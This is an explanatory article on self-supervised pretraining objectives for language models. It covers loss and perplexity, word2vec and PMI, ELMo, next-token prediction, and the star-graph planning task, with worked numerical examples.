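# Self-supervised pretraining objectives for language models: how text supplies its own training signal

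## What it means to train on text without labels

A language model is a neural network that takes some of the words in a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might fill a gap or come next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building one. During pretraining, the training program repeatedly hides part of an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and the network predicts what is missing. The program then checks each prediction against the original text. The hidden words serve as the labels, so nobody has to write them. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and they call the rule for what to hide and how to score the predictions the training objective.

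Much of the appeal of training without labels is scale. Llama 3.1 405B, an example in Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text. Human-labelled datasets are nowhere near that large. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Self-supervised Learning* that one labelling company charged $6.40 to mark out the regions of a single image.

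### One prediction and its score

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to explain what a network has to know about English grammar. The same sentence also helps show how training works.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words are often single tokens, but words in other languages split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. For simplicity, each of the nine words about the keys counts as one token here.

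Suppose a model has the first five, "The keys to the cabinet", and must predict the sixth. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can handle, and these probabilities add up to 1. Say (the figures are made up) that "are" gets 0.40, "were" 0.25 and "is" 0.10, while the many thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.25. The text has "are". The cross-entropy loss for this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token:

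loss = −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92

How the model spread the other 0.60 makes no difference to the score. Had it put only 0.10 on "are", the loss would have been 2.30; with full certainty it would have been zero. For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token at position t)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. For the single prediction above, it is 1/0.40 = 2.5, equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. If the model then gives the next token, "on", a probability of 0.10, the average loss over the two predictions is 1.61 and the perplexity is 5.

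Perplexity depends on how the text is divided into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing models whose tokenisers differ a lot. The two tokens above have a joint probability of 0.04, which gives a perplexity of 5. If another tokeniser split the same two words into four tokens, and the model still gave them a joint probability of 0.04, the perplexity would drop to about 2.2 even though the model had not improved.

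After each batch of training text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and gradient descent then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The network converts each token's raw score into a probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is the probability the token got minus the probability it should have had. For "are" that is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, so its score goes up. For "is" it is +0.10 and for "were" +0.25, so both scores go down. Gradient descent pushes the score for "were" down more than the score for "is", although "The keys to the cabinet were on the table" is good English. Distinguishing a grammatical mistake from an alternative that the writer happened not to choose takes a great many examples.

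### The hidden part is the label

Pretraining objectives vary, but most fit one template. A rule hides part of each text, and the model predicts the hidden part, which serves as the label, from the rest. Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra describe it similarly in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021). *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) more formally defines a process P that takes raw data and returns pairs (x, z), where x is a data point, possibly altered, and z is a program-generated "pseudo-label".

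In the example sentence, one rule shows "The keys to the cabinet" and hides "are", then shows "are" as well and hides "on", continuing this way to the end of the sentence. Another rule hides "are" and shows the words on both sides. Word2vec, an older method, shows only one word and hides its neighbours. All three use the same sentence and require no human effort beyond writing the rule.

The choice between "are" and "is" shows that a word used as a label can carry information about grammar. The verb has to agree with "keys", the head of the subject, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor. A model that went by the most recent noun would choose "is" and get every sentence of this type wrong. Seeing the rest of the sentence doesn't help, because "on the table" fits both verbs equally well. To prefer "are" reliably in sentences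 it has never seen, a model needs something equivalent to the rule "find the subject and ignore the nouns in between". It has to learn this from a corpus in which nobody marked the subject or labeled "keys" as plural.

Predicting text calls for grammar, but a model may not learn it, because simple shortcuts often give the right answer. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on only the nouns before each verb, and it still got about 95% of agreement cases in Wikipedia right, though it did poorly on sentences with attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number). Their word-predicting model did worse than chance on the harder cases, and they concluded that prediction alone was too weak a signal. Results from later models contradicted that conclusion. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models that predict hidden words and models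 that predict the next word are both generally good at agreement, even across nested clauses, though they make more errors as the distance between subject and verb grows and with particular nouns and verbs.

### From pretraining to use

Pretraining produces a base model, which is designed to do little more than continue a text. People usually want to use it for a more specific task, called a downstream task, such as sorting reviews or answering questions. One way to adapt the model is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the pretrained parameters on a smaller dataset for that task. Chat assistants go through a longer process called post-training, which uses example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and rewards for solving problems correctly. Human annotators often write the examples or pick the better answer, so "without labels" describes only pretraining.

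The text a model can use to make a prediction also depends on its network's architecture. Most current language models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions through attention. With causal attention, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, while bidirectional attention lets it use all the visible text. The type of attention has to suit the objective, because a network that must predict "are" from the five preceding tokens would learn nothing if it also had access to "are" itself.

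A decoder is a transformer with causal attention that produces text from left to right. Jurafsky and Martin place GPT, Claude and Llama in this group. An encoder uses bidirectional attention and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Developers mostly fine-tune encoders, of which BERT is the best known, into classifiers. An encoder-decoder combines the two: an encoder processes the input and a decoder writes the output, as in translation.

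### Supervised, unsupervised, or something else

In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and the model learns to reproduce it. Unsupervised learning has no such answers. In clustering, for example, an algorithm might sort ten thousand sentences into groups of similar ones. Researchers can measure how coherent the groups are, but no sentence has a correct group to check against. Self-supervised learning falls between the two because every prediction has a correct answer that nobody had to provide, and the training procedure is the same as in supervised learning.

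The term "self-supervised learning" started in robotics, according to Liu and colleagues, where one sensor's readings served as labels for another's. They define it as learning in which a "semi-automatic" process derives labels from the data itself and the model predicts some of the data from the rest. They count it as a branch of unsupervised learning in the broad sense, because it uses no manual labels, but add that it still works in a supervised way.

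In a Meta AI essay, LeCun and Misra call "unsupervised" an "ill-defined and misleading term" because self-supervised training uses far more feedback than ordinary supervised learning does. University courses still use the term. Hashimoto (2025), in *Pretraining*, a Stanford lecture, describes pretraining as "scaling unsupervised learning on the internet", and Downey (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning*, classes self-supervised learning as a type of unsupervised learning. The term is accurate if it means that no person annotated the data, but not if it means that no example has a correct answer. The choice of term matters little as long as the reader knows which meaning the writer intends.

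### Stars, captions and machine-written text

The definition is harder to apply when the data arrive with something label-like already attached.

Star ratings can serve as labels or as part of the training text. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on telling positive reviews from negative ones, used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. A program converted each reviewer's rating into a category, which gave 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews with no hand-labelling. The paper still calls the method supervised learning. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that included Amazon reviews, with the ratings written into the text as codes, so that a user could ask for a review with a given number of stars. They describe such codes as "preserving the advantages of unsupervised learning".

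Both projects used ratings that customers had written for other customers. The first project's model predicts only the rating, which the researchers chose because it was the task, while the second's predicts it as a few tokens among billions. Linzen and colleagues made a similar distinction. They created about 1.35 million exercises by searching Wikipedia for present-tense verbs and noting whether each was singular or plural, without having to identify the subject. They still called this explicit supervision, because the target was a grammatical category they had chosen, and reserved "without grammatical supervision" for predicting the word itself. The distinction seems sensible but is one of degree, since a corpus containing only reviews, each followed by its star rating, would be hard to classify.

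Image captions make the term "self-supervised" harder to apply. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained a model called CLIP to predict which text belonged to which image in a batch. They note that four earlier projects had learned from images paired with text and had each described their methods differently, as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. CLIP can be called self-supervised because the hidden part, the pairing of image and text, was already present when the data were collected. But a caption describes an image, as an annotator would. If Radford and colleagues had used MS-COCO, a dataset of roughly 100,000 training photos labelled by crowd workers, the same training method would have been supervised.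 The term "self-supervised" therefore refers to how a label came about, regardless of how informative the label is.

When a corpus includes text written by another model and the new model predicts its tokens in the ordinary way, the training is as self-supervised as before. This differs from *self-training*, in which a model that has learned from a few labelled examples assigns labels to unlabelled ones and then learns from those. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, calls self-supervised learning and self-training completely different despite the similar names, although Jurafsky and Martin use both names for next-word prediction. Model-written text can, however, carry human labelling indirectly. A chat assistant's answers reflect the demonstrations and preferences that people supplied in its post-training, and a model that learns from those answers picks up some of that labelling. Makrehchi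 (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, calls generative models "label amplifiers" that extend a small set of human-curated examples over much more data. When a developer has one model write thousands of question-and-answer pairs for another, the pairs have no annotator only if the term is limited to humans.

### Whether the labels are human work after all

These cases support a broader objection that training "without labels" is still a form of human supervision. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, holds that human supervision enters such models through the data and the learning objective. In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker make a related argument about AI on social media, and want researchers to identify where people produce knowledge within work that looks autonomous.

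The objection is, if anything, stronger for text than for images. A camera can take a photograph without anyone operating it, but "are" is in the example sentence because someone who knew English wrote it. People also decide what to hide and which documents to keep. Even Radford and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the method, refer to the "aggregate supervision" in web text, and they think it surpasses what crowd workers have provided in high-quality language datasets.

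Most of this is correct, but it doesn't make the term "self-supervised" false. The term describes a procedure in which a program computes each target from the data, so nobody has to annotate examples to provide targets, and getting more targets requires only more text. It does not imply that the text is free of human knowledge or choices. Makrehchi argues that faster computers will never remove the need for people to specify the objective, define the classes and supply some first examples. That holds for a classifier, but a base model has no classes to define, and the need arises only when somebody wants it to do a particular task.

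Unlabelled text is not necessarily neutral. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". A model trained on enough sentences like this may come to associate professors with men, even though no annotator labelled a professor as male. It learns this from what people write, just as it learns that keys "are" on the table.

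## Learning word vectors from neighbouring words

The simplest thing a program can count in unlabelled text is which words occur near each other. By the 1950s, linguists were arguing that such patterns reveal something about meaning. The distributional hypothesis states that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) retell an example from the American linguist Zellig Harris, in which "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in nearly the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. Someone with enough text and no dictionary could work out that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" mean about the same thing.

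The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957). His example was "ass", which habitually follows "you silly". Computer scientists tend to cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette show that they disagreed. Harris wanted to describe patterns of words without appealing to meaning. Firth thought that neighbouring words gave only one layer of meaning, and that a full account also needed the speakers, the objects around them and what they were doing. The programs in this section use only the neighbouring words, so they are closer to Harris's approach.

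### From a sentence to pairs of words

Word2vec, a program that a Google team released in 2013, gives every word in the vocabulary a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long. Training adjusts these numbers until each word's vector is good at predicting the words around it. Each training example pairs a word with one of its neighbours. With a context window of two words on each side, "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" forms four pairs, with "to", "the", "are" and "on". The window then moves to "are", and so on through billions of words.

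*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) describes two details of the software that matter more than they seem to. First, the program picks a random window size for each word, up to a maximum, so close neighbours enter the training data more often than distant ones. Second, it deletes many occurrences of very common words. It deletes each occurrence of a word with frequency f with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is usually about 0.00001. If "the" makes up 5% of a corpus, the program deletes about 98.6% of its occurrences.

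The deletions happen before words are paired, so the window covers a longer stretch of the original text. If "the", "to", "are" and "on" all drop out of the example, "keys cabinet table" remains, and the neighbours of "cabinet" are now "keys" and "table". These neighbours are better evidence about what a cabinet is, but the shortened text can't be used to learn that "keys" takes "are", because the verb has gone.

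### Skip-gram and its mirror image

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two ways to turn these pairs into a prediction task. Skip-gram takes the middle word w and predicts each neighbour c separately. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word (v_w) and one for when it is a neighbour (u_c). The model's score for a pair is their dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

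p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_c′ · v_w), summing over every word c′ in the vocabulary

The loss is the average of −ln p(c | w) over all the pairs, the same cross-entropy as before.

The other method, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the middle word from that average. Mikolov and colleagues got their best CBOW results with four words on each side.

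Goldberg and Levy offer a reason for giving each word two vectors. A word rarely appears next to itself, so the model should give the pair "dog, dog" a low score. If "dog" had only one vector, the score would be that vector's dot product with itself, which cannot be negative.

### Telling real pairs from random ones

The softmax has a practical problem. Its bottom line adds up a score for every word in the vocabulary, perhaps a million of them, and the program must redo the sum for every pair. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided this with negative sampling. The model no longer has to pick the right neighbour out of the whole vocabulary. It sees one real pair from the text and k fake pairs, each made of the same middle word and a randomly drawn neighbour, and has to say which are real. The loss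 for one real pair is

loss = −ln σ(u_c · v_w) − Σ ln σ(−u_n · v_w), summing over the k random words n

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the real pair "cabinet, keys" scores 2, and two random pairs, "cabinet, Tuesday" and "cabinet, swim", score 0 and −1. The three terms are 0.13, 0.69 and 0.31, for a loss of 1.13. Most of it comes from "Tuesday", which the model cannot yet distinguish from a real neighbour, so the update mainly pushes those two vectors apart.

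Goldberg and Levy point out that without fake pairs, the loss has a trivial solution. If all the vectors are the same and fairly long, every pair scores about 40 and the model classifies them all as real. Mikolov and colleagues found that two to five fakes per real pair were enough for large corpora, and five to twenty for small ones. They drew the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another is only about 32 times as likely to be drawn.

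Negative sampling does give something up. The model no longer produces a probability for each possible neighbour, so it is not a language model, only a way of getting vectors. (A later objective, replaced-token detection, also trains a model to spot substitutes, but inside whole sentences.)

### The table behind the vectors

In early 2014, Goldberg and Levy asked why this training should yield good vectors and answered, "Good question. We don't really know." They had a better answer later that year, when they showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) that skip-gram with negative sampling approximates a table that linguists already knew how to compute by counting.

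The table holds pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Write #(w,c) for the number of times w and c occur as a pair, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs containing each, and |D| for the number of pairs altogether. Then

PMI(w,c) = ln [ #(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if words were placed at random. A PMI of zero means they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. Here is an invented corpus of 1,000 pairs, with three words and three neighbours. PMI is in brackets.

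| | door | milk | the | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 60 (0.41) | 10 (−1.39) | 330 (0.03) | 400 |
| locks | 30 (0.41) | 5 (−1.39) | 165 (0.03) | 200 |
| cows | 10 (−1.39) | 85 (0.75) | 305 (−0.05) | 400 |
| total | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

For "keys, door" the calculation is ln(60 × 1,000 / (400 × 100)) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. The pair "keys, the" has the largest count in the table, 330, but its PMI is close to zero because "the" is about as common next to "keys" as it is next to other words. Although "keys" is twice as common as "locks", their PMI rows are identical.

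To connect this with word2vec, take a single pair and call its score x. Over the whole corpus the model sees the pair as real #(w,c) times. It also sees it as a fake about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times, if the random words come up in proportion to their frequency. The part of the loss that depends on x is therefore

−#(w,c) × ln σ(x) − k × (#(w) × #(c) / |D|) × ln σ(−x)

Setting the slope to zero gives #(w,c) × σ(−x) = k × (#(w) × #(c) / |D|) × σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) is just e^x, the best score is

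x = PMI(w,c) − ln k

With k = 5, "keys, door" is real 60 times and fake 5 × 40 = 200 times. The best score is 0.41 − 1.61 = −1.20, and the model's output at that score is σ(−1.20) = 0.23. This equals 60/260, the share of the pair's occurrences that are real.

"Factorising" means storing the scores as the product of two tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors. The product has a cell for each possible pair of word and neighbour. Since "keys" and "locks" need the same scores with every neighbour, giving them the same vector does not increase the loss. The distributional hypothesis therefore follows from the loss.

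The derivation of this result assumes that every score can vary independently, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table has about 36 billion cells, while two sets of 1,000-number vectors contain about 380 million numbers. Vectors of this length can only approximate the scores, and the loss penalizes errors on frequent pairs most. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match. The 3/4 power also changes the formula slightly.

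Getting closer to the ideal table doesn't always help, either. Levy and Goldberg built a version directly from counts, setting the negative cells to zero. It came within 0.0001% of the best possible loss, while word2vec's vectors were at least 5.97% off. The two matched human judgements of word similarity about equally well. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got 63% right and the counted table 47%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec's extra weight on frequent pairs helped, because grammar depends so much on common words.

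### What the analogies show

The safest claim about these vectors is that similar words have similar vectors. In a map of nouns in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), "mayonnaise", "ketchup" and "mustard" sit closer to one another than to "jam". The more famous claim is that vector arithmetic captures relations between words, so that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

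Mikolov and colleagues wrote nearly 20,000 questions of this type. Skip-gram got 55% of the questions about meaning right and 59% of those about grammar; CBOW got 24% and 64%. A recurrent neural language model that had taken eight weeks to train got 9% and 36%.

These scores overstate how well the arithmetic works, however. The test excludes the question's own words from the possible answers. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains that without this rule the method usually returns one of them, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" tends to give "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, adds that the right answer is often the nearest neighbour of the starting word. "Screaming", for example, is close to "scream" regardless of the arithmetic. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), reports that accuracy drops as the related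 words become less alike, as one would expect if the method relied largely on their closeness.

The analogies still reflect a real regularity in how words occur together. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that each attribute multiplies a word's chance of appearing near another by its own factor. Because PMI is a logarithm, multiplying by a factor becomes adding a number. Switching "masculine" to "feminine" therefore adds the same amount to "king" as to "man" in a table of PMI, and the analogy holds exactly. Real language doesn't fit these assumptions perfectly, but the theory explains an odd result from earlier work. Analogies survive even when researchers remove the pairs that illustrate them, like "king" with "queen", from the corpus,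 because the evidence for them is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

### One vector for "bank"

Words with two meanings are harder for word2vec because it gives each word only one vector. The vector for "bank" pools the neighbours of the financial and riverside senses. Suppose 70% of uses are financial, and "loan" appears near the financial "bank" 20 times as often as chance would predict but near the riverside "bank" only a fifth as often, with the pattern reversed for "river". Across all uses, "loan" then appears near "bank" about 14 times as often as chance would predict, and "river" about 6 times. The single vector has to score well with both words, and it is the same in "the bank of the river" as in "the bank refused the loan". A program can recover some of the difference between the senses by combining the vector with those of nearby words.

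CBOW also ignores word order. With a window of four words on each side of the verb, it averages the same vectors for "The keys for the cabinet are on the table" and "The cabinet for the keys is on the table". It therefore makes the same prediction for both and cannot get both verbs right. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and also that "Canada" and "Air" cannot be combined to give the meaning of "Air Canada", the airline. They handled phrases by finding common ones and treating each as a single word, but this does not help CBOW predict the right verb.

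### ELMo: vectors that depend on the sentence

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, dealt with "bank" by computing a new vector each time a word appears. Their system, ELMo, starts with two language models. One reads left to right and predicts each next token; the other reads right to left and predicts each previous one. Both are LSTMs, networks that read one token at a time and carry a running memory of what they have read. The training loss adds the two together:

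loss = −Σ [ ln p(token k | all earlier tokens) + ln p(token k | all later tokens)]

ELMo is trained to predict words so that it can produce useful word vectors. After pretraining it on about 30 million sentences, Peters and colleagues froze the network and used its internal values as these vectors. Each token has three vectors, one from each layer. The first depends only on the word's spelling, and the other two depend on the sentence. A small set of weights, learned separately for each downstream task, combines the three. In "the bank of the river", the backward model reads "river" before "bank", so the vector for "bank" can reflect the right sense.

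The word "play" shows the difference. Its nearest neighbours in GloVe, another system with one vector per word, include "game", "football" and "multiplayer". When Peters and colleagues gave ELMo's language model a sentence about a Broadway play, the closest match was a sentence about actors in a successful play. For a sentence about a baseball play, the match was another sentence about sport. They also tested the model on choosing dictionary senses, by comparing each word's vector with averages of labelled examples. The second sentence-dependent layer scored 69.0, compared with 65.9 for always guessing the first sense listed and 70.1 for a purpose-built system. The first layer was better at identifying parts of speech, which is a reason to mix layers rather than use only the last.

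Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks, and performance improved on all six. The gain was largest in question answering, where the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8, and small in judging whether one sentence follows from another (88.0 to 88.7). In identifying who did what to whom, a system with ELMo trained on 1% of the labelled data matched the old system trained on 10%.

ELMo also handles word order, because an LSTM that has processed "keys for the cabinet" can be in a different state from one that has processed "cabinet for the keys". But neither of its two models uses the words on both sides to make a prediction. In "the keys for the cabinet are on the table", the forward model predicts "are" without using "on the table", and the backward model predicts it without using "keys". ELMo combines their vectors only afterwards.

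## Predicting the next token

Next-token prediction, also called causal or autoregressive language modelling, trains a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. The forward half of ELMo does this, and most large language models use only forward prediction. In 2026 it is still the standard objective for pretraining large language models, and *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes it as the way developers train modern language models.

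### Splitting a text into predictions

A language model should be able to give a probability to any text, but nobody could store those probabilities in a table. For sequences of just ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need about 10^50 entries, as Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, point out. The chain rule of probability turns the problem into one that a network can learn. The probability of two tokens together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Repeating this for a text of T tokens gives

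p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This factorization is exact, and each factor is the probability of the next token given the tokens before it, so a single network can compute them all. The chain rule also works in any other order, and *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one possible way to split a text.

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

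−ln p(text) = −Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Dividing this by T gives the average cross-entropy loss. Lowering the loss raises the probability the model gives to the text people wrote. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

Maximum likelihood also pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" 60% of the time and "were" 40%. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 on this prediction. A model that gives "are" 0.90 and "were" 0.10 does better whenever the next word is "are", but it pays 2.30 each time the word is "were", and its average loss is 0.98. In general, if p is the distribution in the corpus and q is the model's,

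average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, here 0.67. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.31, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. Only the KL term depends on the model. If 5% of writers had put "is" by mistake, the best model would give "is" a probability of 0.05.

Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so a big enough network could get a very low loss by memorising what came after each one. Developers therefore also measure the loss on text kept out of training.

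Here is the whole example sentence, with invented probabilities. The figures for "are" and "on" are the same as before.

| Earlier tokens | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | keys | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The keys | to | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The keys to | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The keys to the | cabinet | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | 0.40 | 0.92 |
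| … are | on | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| … are on | the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| … are on the | table | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The probabilities multiply to 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 42 billion. The losses add up to 24.45, an average of 2.72 per token and a perplexity of about 15. More than half of the total comes from "keys" and "cabinet", which no rule of grammar could have predicted. If the model learned subject-verb agreement perfectly and shifted the 0.10 probability on "is" to "are", the loss on the verb would fall from 0.92 to 0.69, a drop of less than 1% of the sentence's total. Learning grammar lowers the loss by about this much at a time, repeatedly over the whole corpus.

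### Scoring every position at once

A transformer can make all nine predictions in a single pass. Its input is a start marker followed by the first eight tokens, and at each position it predicts the next token. In attention, each position computes a score for every position it might draw on, and a softmax turns those scores into weights. Causal attention sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The token "are" comes right after "cabinet" in the input, but it cannot affect the prediction made at "cabinet". A document of 1,000 tokens thus provides 1,000 predictions for roughly the computation needed to process it once.

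This works only because the correct earlier tokens are available from the start. If the model's best guess after "The" is "man", the training program still supplies "keys" as the next token and scores how well the model predicts "to" after it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the finished model writes new text, there are no correct tokens to supply, so a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

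Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of next-token prediction often confuse training with generation. Critics commonly object that errors snowball. If each generated token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. But a model that is right 99% of the time has learned its task well, and a program that checks its output and backtracks might recover from its errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor.

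### From guessing letters to GPT-3

People were the first good next-token predictors. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and revealed the correct letter after each guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. Guesses improved with more context. The best first guess with no earlier letters is a space, which is right 18% of the time, while the subject's first guess with 100 earlier letters was right 80 times out of 100.

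Shannon had a subject guess the letters of a passage one by one, and estimated that ordinary English carries around one bit of information per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. Because he relied on a single subject, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the experiment with many people online in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019). Shannon also realised that prediction can compress text, since an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could rebuild the passage from a record of the mistakes alone.

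For decades, computers predicted the next word using tables that counted how often each word followed the previous two. Such tables treat every word as unrelated to every other. Bengio and colleagues explain that having "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in the corpus should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, but in a table it doesn't. They gave each word a vector, fed the vectors of the preceding words into a neural network, and trained the vectors and the network together to maximise the likelihood of the next word. Words with similar roles ended up with similar vectors, so each training sentence also raised the probability of many sentences like it. This model beat the best tables on two corpora. Ten years later, word2vec learned word vectors without training a language model.

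OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, combined next-token prediction with the transformer. The model had 117 million parameters, and OpenAI pretrained it on several thousand unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each downstream task. In the main ablation (an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution), OpenAI skipped the pretraining and trained the same network on the labelled tasks only. The average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Keeping the pretraining but replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average only to 69.1.

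GPT-1 needed labelled examples for every task. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) used the same objective with far more text and parameters, and OpenAI tested whether the models could perform tasks without fine-tuning. It wrote each task as a text whose natural continuation was the answer, such as a passage followed by a question and "A:". On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 without using any of the roughly 127,000 training examples. GPT-3 scored 85 with a few examples in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned system scored about 91. However, GPT-3 was no better than chance at judging whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences.

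These results show that next-token prediction can replace much task-specific training, but not that it is the best pretraining objective for doing so, since none of the experiments included another.

### A planning task that looks trivial

By the chain rule, every distribution over texts, including the texts of a brilliant planner, has some next-token predictor that can represent it. But training may not find that predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle, often called the star-graph or path-star task, to test whether it does.

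A star graph has several arms leading out from a central node. Say the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The prompt lists the six arrows in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 8, so the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The only difficult token is 5, because two arrows leave node 7. An easy way to find it is to work backwards from 8, since the arrow into 8 comes from 2 and the arrow into 2 comes from 5.

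Teacher forcing makes the later tokens too easy. When the model has to predict 2, its input already contains the correct 5 and the prompt's arrow 5→2, so it only has to look up one arrow. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned this lookup, it could learn to work backwards only from predicting the first step. It gets no partial credit there, because a single wrong link anywhere in the chain usually gives the wrong answer.

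They trained models on 200,000 graphs until training accuracy was perfect where possible, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in per cent, with five nodes on each path:

| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
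| Path written in reverse | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Earlier answer tokens hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

Models trained the ordinary way did about as well as picking an arm at random. A smaller transformer failed in the same way, as did Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the 20-arm graph, where the models had trouble even fitting the training data.

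The failure comes from combining next-token prediction and teacher forcing with an answer whose first token depends on its last. The objective and teacher forcing are not enough to cause it by themselves, because the model succeeds on reversed answers when trained with both. Snowballing errors don't explain it either, since the smaller transformer completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly when given the correct first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that no program wrapped around the model could recover the plan. That seems a little strong, because a program could keep sampling paths until one reached the goal, though the model would be contributing little more than guesses.

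Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training removes the shortcut, but it didn't work reliably. GPT-2 Large scored 0% on two-armed graphs with 20-node paths, and models without pretraining mostly failed too.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the explanation. He generated fresh graphs throughout training, which rules out memorising them, and confirmed that small transformers still failed at the original task. Minor changes to the task, such as sometimes placing the goal partway along the arm or mixing graphs of different sizes, made it learnable for small graphs with ordinary next-token training, even though the one-arrow lookup remained available. Frydenlund concludes that the models had failed because the original task included no easier versions of the problem. With easier versions, a model can learn to work back one arrow,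 then two, then three, whereas the original task always requires the whole chain at once.

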